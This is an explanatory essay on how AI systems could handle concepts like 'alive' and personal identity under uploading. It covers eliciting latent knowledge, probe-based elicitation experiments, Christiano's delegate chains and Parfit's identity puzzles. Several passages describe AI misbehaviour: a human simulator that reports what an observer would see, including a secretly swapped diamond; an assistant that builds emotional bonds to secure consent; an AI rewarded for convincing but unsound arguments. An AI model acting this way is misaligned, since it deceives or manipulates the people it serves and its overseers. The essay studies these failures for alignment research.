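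This improves on de Blanc's method because the AI can report when the rules disagree. If an upload is dead under the body rule and alive under the mind rule, the AI can say so instead of valuing the upload at 0.5. This approach may also need surprisingly few answers from people. Of the possible rules for "alive" based on the five features, 7,579 fit past use and common sense. Each yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number of remaining rules, so singling out one rule would take at least 13 answers (2¹² is 4,096 and 2¹³ is 8,192).

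But people must be able to answer the AI's questions. The designers of Happy Faces knew they wanted the rule based on the face. Even philosophers disagree about uploads, and Williams's two stories suggest that one person may give different answers to two descriptions of the same procedure. People would still have to work out their answer after the AI had found the right question to ask.

It also has to find the right rules to compare. A search for rules that disagree could produce endless silly ones, such as one that counts people as alive only on weekdays. But if the AI drops every rule that seems silly, it might also drop a distinction people would care about once they noticed it. Flint's dog owner had never heard of left-handed and right-handed molecules, so she would probably have dismissed any rule for "healthy" that mentioned them.

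### Do language models notice questions without plain answers?

There is little direct evidence on whether methods for eliciting knowledge respond sensibly to questions without clear answers. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They studied unsupervised elicitation, which tries to get accurate answers from a language model without any correct labels, and easy-to-hard generalisation, which trains on easy labelled questions in the hope that the result will also work on hard ones.

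In some of the methods, researchers ask the model whether a statement is true and compare the probabilities of the possible replies. Others use a probe, a simple formula that calculates a truth score from the model's internal activity. To train one kind of probe, researchers add "Yes" and then "No" to the same question and record the activity each time. They then look for a pattern that gives the two versions confident and opposite scores. They don't need to know which version is true to do this. Researchers trained the easy-to-hard probe on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger.

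Canavan and colleagues tested how the methods handle questions without an objective answer by mixing two kinds of statement. Some were solutions to school maths problems, one correct and one incorrect for each problem. Others were claims about what is politically right, typical of either liberals or conservatives. A good method would score correct solutions very high, incorrect solutions very low, and political claims in between.

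They measured two things. The first was how well a method separated correct from incorrect solutions, expressed as the chance that it scores a random correct solution above a random incorrect one. Guessing would give 0.5, and some methods achieved more than 0.8. The second was relative confidence, which is the share of the total variation in scores that comes from the maths. If both kinds of statement have the same average score, this is

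relative confidence = *V*(maths) / (*V*(maths) + *V*(politics)),

where *V* is the variance, a measure of how widely the scores spread. If all the political claims scored exactly in the middle, relative confidence would be 100%. If their scores spread as widely as the maths scores, it would be 50%.

Every unsupervised or easy-to-hard method scored below 60%. On the same assumption about averages, the maths scores spread at most about 1.2 times as widely as the political ones. Methods that could distinguish correct arithmetic from incorrect therefore gave political claims nearly as confident scores as they gave sums. This is discouraging because the political claims should have been easy to recognise as a different kind of statement, whereas "The upload is alive" looks much more like an ordinary statement of fact.

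However, the mixture was artificial. Canavan and colleagues note that maths solutions and political claims look so different that some methods sorted statements by the dataset they came from. The test used the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, a 2024 model that had not been trained as an assistant and could not reason step by step before answering. The result is therefore a warning about these methods, but it does not show how often a current assistant would notice that a question was unclear.

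Another part of the work is relevant to cases where features that usually occur together no longer do. Canavan and colleagues asked about one feature of a statement while a different, more noticeable feature was also present. They used a smaller, 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1.

| What the researchers asked about | Competing feature | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a maths solution is correct | A character in the prompt agrees with it | Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy |
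| Whether a maths solution is correct | Extra punctuation | Most stayed within 5 points |
| Whether a maths solution is correct | Past or future tense | Most stayed within 2 points |
| Whether a political statement is factually correct | Its political leaning | All but one family of methods followed the leaning more than the facts |
| Whether an online comment is sexually explicit | Whether it is toxic | All but one method followed toxicity about as much or more |

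Canavan and colleagues suspect that the methods pick out whichever feature is most prominent in the model, whatever the question asks. If this also happened with "alive", an AI might judge Ruth's upload by whether it talks like a living person, because talk is the most prominent feature in its data. It would answer confidently without recognising that the concept no longer applied.

Unclear cases are also rare in ordinary data, and a further experiment suggests this could be a problem. The task was to rank safe computer commands above malicious ones. When 99% or all of the commands in the training set were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one more than 75% of the time. It reached 87% with the larger model but only 67% with the smaller one. Rarity did not always hurt performance, though. On maths, two kinds of probe did about as well or better when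 every solution in the training set was wrong, although they did much worse when every solution was right.

Canavan and colleagues tried combining several probes, and also tried mixing easy labelled questions with hard unlabelled ones. Both approaches sometimes helped, but neither was reliable. They warn that such failures could go unnoticed in practice, because people would use these methods when they had no correct answers to check against.

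Designers could instead show an AI examples that people have already marked as unclear. For comparison, Canavan and colleagues labelled political claims "indeterminate", or gave them a target score of 0.5, in some versions of their methods. They also cite earlier work in which supervised training partly reduced models' false answers to questions beyond their ability. For "alive" and "the same", people could supply many puzzles, such as patients on ventilators and rebuilt ships.

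But a human simulator could score perfectly on these examples by predicting when a person watching the footage would hesitate. If an AI secretly replaced the diamond's atoms one at a time over many years, the owner would see nothing odd, so the human simulator would say the diamond was safe, while someone who knew what had happened would be unsure. A conjuring trick could cause the opposite mistake, because the audience is baffled even though the coin is in a definite place. To learn when a question is really unclear, an AI would have to judge by what is happening in the room, as the direct translator does. Nobody yet knows how to train an AI to do this reliably.

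## Can the hard questions be passed step by step to later people?

An AI that cannot tell where "alive" stops applying might still act well if it could leave the unclear cases to people who understand them better. Christiano and colleagues base their plan for guiding a powerful AI on this idea, which they call indirect normativity. It defines the AI's goal by what people would conclude after reflection instead of stating the goal directly. A present person hands the judgment to a delegate, who hands it to another, and the last delegate in a long chain judges the far future.

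The plan assumes that someone has solved ELK. The evaluation simulator that Friedl and colleagues warn about could mislead every delegate in the chain.

### How one person picks the next

Suppose Nora is healthy and her AI is deciding whether to lock her front door tonight. The simplest form of the procedure has four steps.

1. The AI predicts what could follow from each option, including what Nora would be like tomorrow in each case.
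2. Nora asks narrow questions about these possible people, such as whether they had enough to eat. If the Nora behind the locked door got her dinner and the other one missed it, she will probably prefer the first. She picks the person whose decisions she would most trust, and this is the first delegate, *H*₁.
3. *H*₁ picks *H*₂ in the same way, *H*₂ picks *H*₃, and so on. These people do not exist yet, so the AI has to predict whom they would pick.
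4. After a great many steps, the AI predicts how much the final delegate would like each action open to it today, and chooses on that basis.

By default, Nora picks a near-future version of herself, because she trusts people much like her. She may instead pick someone she considers wiser, though Christiano and colleagues expect she would usually want to think for longer first.

They admit that the real procedure would be messier. A delegate might have no food for the night and wish the AI had acted differently the week before. The AI has to take such a wish into account in advance, or it would have no reason to prepare for her needs. So it would have to answer questions such as what Nora would say next week if it did one thing today and another tomorrow. They are not sure an AI could do this.

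They don't expect any AI to predict the opinions of distant people in detail. An AI can know that later people will be unhappy if they have lost all their power, even if it doesn't know what they would have done with that power.

This seems to avoid concept breakdown. Nora compares possible versions of herself who all have her body and nearly all her memories, and she asks them about everyday things such as dinner. She never has to say whether a society of merged uploads is good, or even alive. By the time someone has to judge a merged mind, that person may have grown up among merged minds. Similarly, after years of caring for brain-dead patients on ventilators, doctors still disagreed about whether the patients were dead, but they understood much better what they were disagreeing about.

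### Small steps and long distances

Neighbours in the chain can be very similar while its two ends have almost nothing in common. Suppose each delegate keeps 99% of the previous delegate's traits, such as memories, loyalties and habits of thought, and lost traits never return. After *n* steps, the remaining share of Nora's traits is 0.99ⁿ.

| Share kept at each step | After 100 steps | After 500 steps | After 3,650 steps (one a day for ten years) |
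|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.7% | Almost nothing |
| 99.9% | 90% | 61% | 3% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 95% | 69% |

No single step in the top row would have worried anyone. Each delegate looked at someone 99% like herself and reasonably said yes.

The figures are invented, and people may not change like this. Perhaps half of Nora's traits are so deep that they never change, and the other half fade by 2% at each step. The first delegate would again keep 99% of her traits, but after 500 steps the share would have settled at about 50% instead of falling below 1%. After two steps, the two patterns differ by only about 0.01 percentage points, so Nora could not tell from the beginning of the chain which pattern it was following.

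Drift also doesn't prove that the last delegate is a bad judge. Nora would lose a trait if she gave up a prejudice or if she stopped caring about her brother. Both losses count the same in the calculation, although she would welcome the first and dread the second.

*Later Selves and Moral Principles* (Parfit, 1973) distinguishes connectedness, which consists of direct links such as remembering a particular day, from psychological continuity, which needs only an overlapping chain of such links. Nora can have continuity of memory with a day in her childhood even if she remembers nothing about it. Connectedness can weaken until none is left, but continuity as Parfit defined it has no degrees. The chain of delegates guarantees continuity, while the table measures connectedness.

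Philosophers disagree about which of the two a person needs. According to *Is connectedness necessary to what matters in survival?* (2001), the standard psychological view is that someone in the future can be you without any direct connection to you. Lewis thought connectedness was necessary, and he accepted that a body that lived long enough would eventually belong to a different person. The five-hundredth delegate could still be Nora on the standard view, but on Lewis's view she would have handed the future to a stranger, though one she reached through people she trusted.

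### The Combined Spectrum

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagined a surgeon with a row of switches connected to Parfit's brain. The first switch would replace a few of his memories with ones that fit the life of Napoleon. Other switches would each change his character slightly, for example by making him more bad-tempered. With every switch flipped, the resulting person would be wholly like Napoleon. As with the gradual replacement of Dave's neurons, the reasoning is that if no single switch can make the difference between life and death, Parfit would survive even if the surgeon flipped them all.

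Parfit noticed that this resembles the sorites paradox, an ancient puzzle about heaps. Removing one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap. But if it always did, someone could remove grain after grain and still have a heap when only one was left. This doesn't trouble people much, because they accept that "heap" has borderline cases and don't think a hidden fact settles whether sixteen grains are enough. But Parfit pointed out that most people believe the question "Will I be alive tomorrow?" must always have a yes or no answer.

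His Combined Spectrum challenges this belief further. In the version in MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes, a surgeon replaces 1% of both Parfit's body and his mind in the first case, 2% in the next, and so on up to 100%, when the resulting person is Greta Garbo. Parfit thought it "could not be clearer" that this last person would not be him. Anyone who still insists that every case has a yes or no answer must therefore believe in a sharp boundary, where losing a few more cells and a few more memories makes the difference between life and death. Parfit found that incredible and concluded that the cases in the middle have no answer to discover. According to teaching notes from Pomona College, he thought "yes" and "no" were equally appropriate there.

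Another set of notes from Pomona College explains why this is hard to accept. Suppose it is indeterminate whether I am the person who will wake up in a white room. Then it must also be indeterminate whether I will see white walls, yet it seems that I either will or won't. The notes jokingly suggest believing in immaterial souls, which would restore a definite answer. Parfit thought there could have been evidence for something like souls, such as many people having accurate memories of Bronze Age lives, but there is none.

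Nora's chain resembles Parfit's Combined Spectrum, but each of her delegates inherits something from the one before. Each of Parfit's cases is a separate operation on him as he is now, and the woman at the far end, Garbo, inherits nothing from him. Someone who thinks continuity is enough for survival can therefore say that Nora survives her chain but that Parfit would not survive becoming Garbo.

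### What a chain of "yes" answers supports

A "yes" at every step sometimes guarantees a "yes" from end to end, but this depends on the question.

| Question at each step | Does it carry over from end to end? |
|---|---|
| Is she descended from the one before? | Yes |
| Is she the same person as the one before? | Yes, if every answer is strictly true |
| Does she remember being the one before? | No |
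| Does the one before trust her judgment? | No |

In the Combined Spectrum, the answer to "Is this the same person?" seems to be "yes" for every neighbouring pair, but the two ends are clearly different people. At least one "yes" must therefore be less than strictly true, though nobody can say which. Some philosophers think truth comes in degrees and each "yes" is very slightly less than fully true, with the shortfalls adding up. So a long chain of answers that merely look clear is weak support for a "yes" about the two ends.

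The procedure depends on trust, which does not pass from one person to the next even when every answer is true. If a friend recommends a plumber, the plumber recommends an electrician, and the electrician recommends a cousin as a babysitter, most parents will want to meet the cousin first. Nora applies her own standards only when she picks *H*₁. Each later choice depends on the standards of the delegate making it, which may have shifted a little.

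Clearing up what "the same person" means would therefore not be enough. Pummer, in *Sorites on What Matters*, discusses a similar argument about populations. A world of ten billion people with excellent lives seems worse than a larger one whose people are only slightly less well off, and that world seems worse than a still larger one with slightly worse lives. Repeating this leads to an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living, which most people do not consider best. Several philosophers have treated such arguments like the paradox of the heap, which depends on a vague word. Pummer argues against doing so, because someone could understand every comparison in the population argument perfectly and still reject its conclusion. Delegates could make similar trades, each knowingly accepting a slight loss of compassion for a larger gain in knowledge, until the last one knew nearly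 everything and cared about nobody.

### Who can be a delegate?

The AI also needs a list of candidates. The list is easy to make for Nora, because everyone she is likely to consider is an ordinary living person, but it is already disputed for Ruth, who could be an upload by tomorrow morning.

The default is a near-future version of oneself. If the AI counts only people with living bodies as near-future versions of Ruth, it has sided with the animalists. If it includes the upload, it has sided with the psychological view. It cannot settle this by looking for the smallest change, because the upload would have nearly all of Ruth's memories and none of her body, and the size of the change depends on which of these the AI compares.

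The AI could instead list every candidate without saying which of them is Ruth. She could choose her sister, and Christiano and colleagues would even let her choose a machine, so the upload could be a sensible choice without being Ruth or even being alive. This reply is strong, because Ruth may be unsure whether she would wake up as the upload and still be confident that it would manage her affairs as she would.

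But in the fuller version of the procedure, each person picks the next delegate and also says how much she likes what is happening in the world. Ruth wants to live, so to rate a future in which only the upload remains, she has to decide whether she has survived in it or died. Someone also still has to decide what counts as a candidate for delegate. The candidates might include a merger of Ruth and Sam, a saved copy that nobody has run yet, or a program that a company trained on Ruth's letters and that would accept the job in her voice.

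Ruth's first choice may also look right afterwards even if it was wrong. If she picks the upload, *H*₁ will remember signing the forms and waking up in the computer, and will probably conclude that people survive uploading, as it would even if Ruth had died in the scanner. If she rules out uploads, her later delegates may all have living bodies and go on doubting that people survive uploading. Christiano and colleagues propose that people in one possible future rate a different one, so that the AI gains nothing by making people easy to please. This is a useful safeguard against manipulation, but the upload would still believe that it had survived when it judged another future.

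Copies cause a problem even when all the candidates agree about survival. Because the future is uncertain, Nora or Ruth would pick a range of possible delegates, and one suggestion is that a random member of this range should rate the next. Suppose the AI thinks it equally likely that tomorrow will contain one Ruth or 251 copies of her. If it first picks a future at random and then a Ruth from that future, the single Ruth will do the rating half the time. If it picks at random from all 252 possible Ruths, she will do it only 0.4% of the time. Christiano and colleagues say that combining delegates' views raises difficult questions, but they believe people can resolve them. The choice between these two rules depends partly on whether each copy counts as a separate person.

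### Air that slowly damages judgment

A delegate may be well fed and cheerful but have lost the ability to judge. Christiano and colleagues discuss two ways this could happen, and their defence against one makes the other worse.

In the first, a brilliant marketer who wants the world to contain as many paperclips as possible chooses a ten-second advertisement for Nora to watch. Five years later she decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes herself to making them. She can find nothing wrong with how she reached this opinion. But before she watched the advertisement, she would not have cared which of many she saw, and in nearly all the futures where she saw a different one, she still thinks a world full of paperclips would be bad. The AI should therefore go by the view she holds in most of the possible futures.

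In the second case, people need a particular mixture of gases to think properly. If the mixture changes slightly, they notice nothing at first, but over a long time they lose their reason. The change could be so gradual that an outside observer would not recognise it, because by the time it mattered, the people's lives would be too unfamiliar to judge. An AI that compared many possible atmospheres would find that the ordinary one led to unusual conclusions.

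| What varies | Nora's judgment stays sound | Nora's judgment fails | The majority rule favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 advertisements | 99 | 1 | Sound judgment |
| 100 atmospheres | 1 | 99 | Failed judgment |

Christiano and colleagues would keep the majority rule as a starting point but let the AI overrule it when one set of conditions is closest to those that people are adapted to. The AI would not need to know why the other gases were harmful. They warn against simply favouring whatever would have happened anyway, because a manipulator might have arranged that. They also advise changing people's conditions slowly. They expect fairly simple reasoning to be enough at first, because this case, unlike the marketer's, involves no one trying to outwit people. They see this as a general danger of rapid technological change rather than a problem with AI alignment as such.

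Changing things slowly helps only if someone can notice the harm before it reaches everybody. Cars burned leaded petrol for decades before researchers established that the lead was lowering children's intelligence. The researchers relied partly on comparing children who had absorbed more lead with children who had absorbed less. If everyone had absorbed the same amount, the damage would have been much harder to find. This suggests that a careful society should leave some people in the old conditions, although it would still have to decide whom to believe if the two groups disagreed.

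Mistakes that damage judgment are worse than others because they are also harder to correct. Suppose delegates with sound judgment have a 1% chance of making a serious mistake at each step, and later delegates have a 20% chance per step of noticing and repairing it. In the long run, the chain will be in error about 5% of the time (0.01/0.21). If the mistake makes delegates less able to notice it, so that the chance of repair falls to 0.1% per step, that share rises to about 91% (0.01/0.011).

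An upload cannot simply return to the conditions in which people learned to judge well. Those conditions include sleep, hunger, ageing and the company of others who cannot be switched off. An upload could do without any of these, and nobody knows which of them matter. To approximate those conditions, an AI could give the upload a simulated body and run it at the speed of normal life. But the AI could not say whether living among simulated friends or talking to real ones through a screen was closer to Ruth's old life without some idea of what had made her judgment good.

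### Is this any different from growing up?

Christiano and colleagues reply that people without AI depend on the same kind of chain, which they compare to a bucket brigade. Every day people make choices that affect who they will be tomorrow, then rely on that future self to choose well, and nobody inspects the whole chain. Small errors could ruin the process, but Christiano and colleagues consider this risk essentially inevitable because it exists with or without AI. Later people would also have many generations to learn and could build any tools they needed. If even they could not work out what a good future would be, Christiano and colleagues see little hope that anyone could.

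This is a good answer to someone who demands a guarantee. A slave trader in 1700 would have been appalled by his descendants' opinions, but that is no reason to return to his. If people had required every later generation to hold opinions the first would approve of, they would have prevented much moral progress along with any decline.

The comparison is weaker when change is fast. A hundred generations take about 2,500 years, while a hundred daily steps take a little over three months. Generations also overlap, so older people can criticize how the young have changed, and they are sometimes right. If everyone took the same enhancement within a year, nobody who still thought the old way would be left to point out what had been lost.

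Ordinary generations also share a starting point. Each begins with babies whose bodies and brains are much like those of babies thousands of years ago, and who will fear pain and become attached to the people who raise them. Opinions may drift a long way, but these traits return in each generation, like the half of Nora's traits that never fade. Uploading and enhancement could change these traits as well as people's opinions.

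The AI also searches through millions of possible tomorrows for the one whose Nora seems most trustworthy, whereas in ordinary life nobody selects her tomorrow this way. Suppose one possible Nora in a million seems unusually wise only because something has damaged her capacity for doubt. She would almost never come about by chance, but a search might pick her out. Christiano and colleagues mention this danger of "adverse selection" and suggest that it may sometimes be better to delegate to a range of people than to a single favourite.

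People can avoid most of these differences by changing slowly and keeping their bodies for now, as they could under a temporary conservative rule. The comparison with growing up then holds fairly well, and their chain may not reach an upload for generations. But Ruth's illness leaves her no time for small steps, so she would have to decide about uploading before any wiser delegate could help her.

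## What would it take to answer the questions instead of avoiding them?

Ruth's doctors expect her to live two more months. The company can scan her brain while it still works well, but the scan will destroy it, so she can't wait for wiser people to decide. If she refuses and is wrong, nobody will be able to correct the mistake. An AI that avoids judging uploads would still have to respond somehow if she asked whether to sign.

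A whole society could face a similar deadline. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* warns that even a single upload could turn into a vast population of very fast thinkers. Lawmakers would have to decide whether copies could vote or own property before that happened, because the copies might control lawmaking afterwards.

Ruth could try to answer her question in four ways. An AI that had solved ELK would help with each, but only up to a point.

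| Way of answering | What an honest AI could tell Ruth | What she or others must still judge |
|---|---|---|
| Ask which parts of survival matter | What the upload would remember, want and do | How much each part is worth |
| Redefine "alive" for a purpose | What would happen under each definition | Whose purposes the word should serve |
| Let Ruth write her own test | Whether the upload would pass | Whether it is a good test |
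| Let the AI do the philosophy | Which of her beliefs contradict each other | Which belief to give up |

### Asking which parts matter

Parfit would tell Ruth to ask how much of what matters in survival she will keep, rather than whether she will survive. Moore and Gottlieb, in *Never forget where you came from*, trace this advice to two of his cases. The Combined Spectrum suggests that "Will it be me?" can be an empty question. In the Branch Line, a scanner sends a copy of Parfit to Mars without destroying him, but damages his heart, leaving him only days to live. The copy is not Parfit, yet he thinks he has just as much reason to care about its future as about his own.

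Ruth can imagine her own version, in which a gentler scan leaves her in bed, still dying, and a nurse tells her that the upload is running in the next room and feels wonderful. She probably cares about the things Parfit thinks she should if this would console her, but not if it would feel like hearing good news about a twin.

She could then ask the AI narrow questions, such as whether the upload would remember her wedding or want to finish the book she is writing. Suppose it would run for 20 years, which is 240 months. Let *w* be the value she puts on a month of its life, as a share of the value of a month of her own. If nothing else matters to her, the scan is the better choice when

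240*w* > 2, or *w* > 0.8% approximately.

So she can make a reasonable choice without knowing whether the upload is Ruth, or whether *w* is 10% or 90%. But if she cares only about the life of her body, *w* is zero and no number of years will change her mind. The AI cannot find the right value of *w* by studying the upload.

The parts may also be worth little separately. Ruth might not care at all about a file of her memories that nobody ever runs, and not much about a happy stranger who remembers none of her life. She might still care a lot about a happy person who has her memories. An AI that valued each part alone and added up the results could badly misjudge what she wants, so it would also have to ask her about combinations.

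Some parts are unclear too. Engineers sometimes run important software on two computers in step, so that one can take over if the other fails. If the upload had a headache while running on such a system, people could know everything about the two computers and still disagree about whether there was one headache or two. They might also disagree about whether a program can have a headache at all.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, finds a version of Parfit's view easy to live with. In *What counts as death?*, he says that in an important sense he stops existing every moment and a new person replaces him. He cares about this new person much as he cares about a friend, because the new person shares his relationships and projects. If someone vaporised him and built a copy elsewhere, he would think of it as teleporting.

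He presents this as how things feel to him, and suggests that anyone who finds it horrifying try believing it for a week. He expects they would soon feel and act normally. They may, but a week of ordinary life is a poor test of the view. Whoever wakes up each morning will have the same body as well as the same projects, so a person who cares about the body will have nothing to miss. Ruth would be relying on the view in a case where the body and the projects do not both continue.

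### Would anything be left to value?

Parfit's advice assumes that Ruth can drop the question of identity and still care about memories, feelings and wishes. In 2012, Wei Dai suggested that those concepts might fail too, and that people might face the kind of ontological crisis that de Blanc had described in AIs.

Dai imagined a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. Its model of the world contains coins, furniture and pets, and its goal is about those things. Then a prankster replaces the model with one based on particle physics. The robot's goal refers to coins, but the new model contains only particles, so the robot crashes.

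People's everyday model contains a self, other people and inert matter, and it treats pain as a label attached to a person. Physics has no such labels. So far people have kept the everyday model and used physics when they needed better predictions. This works well because nobody has to say which movements of particles count as pain or as the self. Dai doubted that it would still work if people had countless copies or merged into groups with no clear boundaries. Dai suggested that there may be no principled way to translate human values into a more accurate model. Dai did not claim to know this, but thought that people dismissed this kind of nihilism too quickly.

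One commenter replied that values do not stop applying when people learn what the world consists of. A brain already turns the physical world into an everyday picture and reacts to the picture, so its reactions are about the physical world whether or not the person knows any physics. Learning more lets people notice faults in their old judgments, but it does not make those judgments meaningless. Dai answered that the process of turning the physical world into an everyday picture would have to work for every possible state of the world, and could not see what process would. Ruth's brain would certainly react to any description of the upload, but Williams's two stories suggest that the reaction might depend on how someone described the scan.

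Another commenter thought the difficulty was that there were too many possible translations, and that adding requirements would never narrow them down to one. This fits the example of "alive", where many different rules agree about every familiar case. The view is more hopeful than nihilism, but Ruth would still have to choose among the translations.

The most detailed reply is *Rescuing the utility function*, an article on Arbital, a website that explained mathematics and AI alignment. Suppose people valued warmth for its own sake and then discovered that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They could despair because there was no "real" heat, or keep valuing heat now that they knew what it was. The article recommends that they keep valuing it, because warm water is still warm and something made of parts can still be valuable.

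Arbital admits that logic alone cannot establish this. Someone who had lost every feeling about warmth would be just as consistent as someone who now valued moving particles. Arbital instead asks people who are still confused which of the two they would rather become. Most would surely rather keep their values, and the same argument gives Ruth a good reason to keep caring about pain after she learns how neurons produce it.

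It helps her less with the upload. Heat is an easy case because the motion of particles matches the old concept almost exactly. *Ontological Crises* (2018) criticizes the usual examples of such crises because people can tell fairly easily how they would want to resolve them. Arbital also considers a harder case, in which people had valued the "heat" of a fireplace and of chili peppers as one thing, then learned that the two were physically different. They might value both, or change their minds about one. "Alive" is more like this harder case, because a living body and a continuing mind had always looked like one thing.

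In *Beware Selective Nihilism*, Dai (2012) warns against settling the matter as Ruth might be tempted to, by deciding that bodies were never important. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI safety researcher, had argued from quantum physics that particles have no individual identities, so survival cannot depend on keeping the same ones. Dai objected that physics has no basic property of happiness either, and nobody concludes that happiness is worthless. A commenter defended Yudkowsky by saying that happiness may still consist of something physical, whereas "the same particle" makes no sense. Dai answered that this rules out only one account of physical continuity. Yudkowsky would also have to rule out every other account, including one based on a brain that functions without interruption.

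Another commenter doubted that people care about physical continuity, since viewers of *Star Trek* accept its transporter. Carl Shulman replied that the transporter looks like instant travel on screen. He thought viewers would react very differently if they saw it slowly burn the traveller to ashes and grow a replacement in a vat. Ruth's scan, which involves freezing and slicing her brain, looks more like Shulman's version than the one on screen.

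Dai advises keeping every apparent value for now, because someone who wrongly discards one may live without it for so long that the error becomes permanent. For a healthy person, this is a reason to wait. Ruth cannot keep both kinds of continuity beyond the next two months, so for her it is only a reason to count losing her body as a possible loss.

### Redefining "alive" for a purpose

People could also give the word "alive" a new meaning. Philosophers call the deliberate improvement of concepts "conceptual engineering", and Alexis Burgess and David Plunkett call the question of which concepts people ought to use "conceptual ethics". A conceptual engineer would ask what people need the word for, rather than what it had meant all along, and choose a meaning that served that need, much as American lawmakers did with brain death.

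Philosophers of technology speak of conceptual disruption when an invention makes this necessary. Sometimes people have no concept that fits the new thing, but "person", "program" and "recording" all fit an upload to some extent, and each brings different rules.

Whether Ruth's upload counts as alive might need different answers for different laws. Laws against killing protect beings who can suffer and want to go on living. If the upload is conscious, a court could reasonably treat deleting it as killing someone. But suppose a fund pays Ruth a pension of $20,000 a year until she dies, and has budgeted $300,000 for 15 more years. If the upload also counts as alive for the pension, it could collect payments for centuries. Lawmakers might decide that when Ruth's body dies, her pension ends but her marriage continues.

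An AI could help by forecasting the effects of each definition, such as how many pension funds would fail or how often relatives would press sick people to sign. Those questions have definite answers, but lawmakers would still have to decide whose interests counted for more. They would also hear from people with a stake in the decision. The company would sell more scans if the law counted uploading as survival, while heirs would inherit sooner if it didn't.

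This method could give the courts everything they need without settling Ruth's original worry. She wants to know whether she will wake up in the computer, and a statute cannot change that. Yudkowsky made a similar point in reply to Dai. His beliefs about identity determine what he expects to see after stepping into a transporter, so he did not think identity could be only a question of values. Dai replied that the answer depends on what one means by a person. People are basic objects in our everyday model but not in physics, so we expect one correct answer even where none exists.

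If Yudkowsky is right, a legal definition could be very useful and still be wrong about Ruth. If Dai is right, she has nothing more to discover, and a well-chosen definition may be the best anyone can offer her. The AI could not settle this disagreement by reporting more facts about the scan.

It is also hard to make a new meaning last. Herman Cappelen, one of the best-known defenders of conceptual engineering, thinks that people have very little control over how meanings change. AI may make this worse. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that no fixed statement of human values can keep a powerful AI reliably aligned, partly because the AI will change the world in which people gave the words their meaning.

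One of the paper's examples is "consent". Designers train an assistant to obtain consent, by which they mean the user's explicit approval. The assistant then becomes part of the user's life and learns to build an emotional bond with her, because trusting users are easier to help. Now she approves things she would never have approved without the bond. She has consented in the sense the designers used, but perhaps not in the sense they cared about. The same problem arises with "transparency" if an AI gives clear explanations that do not match how it reached its answers.

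Spizzirri says retraining on new preferences would not fix this, because people would express those preferences in the old vocabulary. Regular updates would only replace one fixed target with another. The paper combines this problem with two older ones: facts about what people choose do not establish what they ought to choose, and some values, such as liberty and equality, may have no common scale. The usual remedies undermine one another. For example, keeping several values separate instead of combining them into one score does not help if the meaning of each one keeps changing.

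The examples are less novel than the paper suggests. Lawyers recognised undue influence long before AI, and people have always known that a convincing explanation can be false. The assistant separated features that usually occur together, which made an old distinction matter in everyday life but did not create a new kind of consent. This is still a serious problem for an AI that learned only the word "consent", but people can often describe the problem with concepts they already have.

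An honest reporter could therefore deal with much of the "transparency" example by saying whether an explanation matched the AI's actual computation. Consent is harder. Suppose an AI has cared for Ruth for a year and she signs because she trusts it. The AI could truthfully say that she would have refused to sign if a stranger had given her the same advice. But people often have good reason to trust those who have cared for them, so this would not show whether she consented freely.

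Spizzirri would rather build AI whose values keep developing through its dealings with people, but says nobody yet knows whether this is possible. Such an AI could revise its understanding of "alive" when the world changed, but it could also revise it badly, so people would need some way to tell good revisions from bad ones.

### Letting Ruth write her own test

Patients can already record in advance which treatments they would refuse. Ruth could write down what would count as her survival, and her AI could act on it. This would avoid imposing one theory on everybody when even the philosophers in the surveys are divided.

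People can be quite specific about what counts as surviving an upload. The forum post *Continuity in uploading* describes someone who would regard a destructive copy as death and try to avoid it. They would probably accept a slower method, in which a computer connected to the living brain gradually takes over most of the thinking and carries on after the brain dies. An AI could apply a test like this by asking what happened to the brain and when. If Ruth required the upload to remember at least 95% of the events she can recall today, the AI could check that too.

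It is less clear that Ruth can decide for herself what counts as survival. *My attitude towards death* (2022) discusses people who lost a long-standing fear of death after meditation, drugs or philosophical argument changed their idea of personal identity. They may have corrected a mistake, or their values may have shifted. The post draws no sharp line between these explanations and describes both as a bit strange. If people can be mistaken about survival, Ruth's test could be wrong, just as she could be wrong about how long she can live without oxygen. If survival is a question of values, two otherwise similar women could choose opposite tests and both be right.

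Self-chosen tests would also give people and AIs bad incentives. Someone might write that she survives as long as anyone remembers her name. An AI whose goal is to keep people alive by their own standards could then succeed by putting up a plaque, and it would have a reason to talk everyone else into equally easy tests. Ruth might loosen her test out of fear. If the test she wrote at 40, when she was healthy, ruled out uploading and the one she wrote last week allows it, the AI has to choose which to follow.

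Her test also affects other people. If Ruth accepts a merger as survival and Sam does not, the merged mind will be Ruth but not Sam, although it has equally strong links to both. A convicted murderer could write that he dies in the scan, and his upload could claim that it had committed no crime. A court would have to reject that claim and apply its own test.

These objections are much weaker if Ruth's test governs only her decision to sign. Nobody else has a better claim to make that decision, and she can make it without binding the pension fund or the courts. But although the AI would be respecting her choice, it might still have no idea whether she had survived.

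### Letting the AI do the philosophy

Ruth might ask the AI for help with the philosophy as well as the facts, and it could start by teaching her new concepts. An AI could explain left-handed and right-handed molecules to Flint's dog owner in a few minutes, and she could then ask narrow questions about them. Similarly, Ruth could learn the difference between connectedness and continuity and then ask how much of each the upload would have.

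The AI could also point out contradictions. Suppose Ruth accepts every step of Chalmers's argument from gradual replacement but still believes that instant uploading would kill her. The AI could show her that these beliefs conflict, and she could check this for herself, but she couldn't tell from logic alone which of them is false.

She could then ask the AI for its own answer. Dai thinks settling disputes about values requires at least a breakthrough in metaphilosophy, the study of how philosophy works and how people should do it. The breakthrough would have to identify the right way to reflect on such questions and convince everyone to accept it. Dai thinks another obstacle is that people use moral views partly to compete for status and do not like to admit it.

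Dai is pessimistic about this and has compared AI doing philosophy to AI generating hands, which early image generators notoriously got wrong. Anyone can catch those errors by counting fingers, but nobody has a comparable way to check a theory of survival. If designers reward an AI for arguments that people find convincing, it may learn to make convincing arguments whether or not they are sound. The human simulator fails in the same way, but with philosophical questions even the designers may not know what a truthful answer would be.

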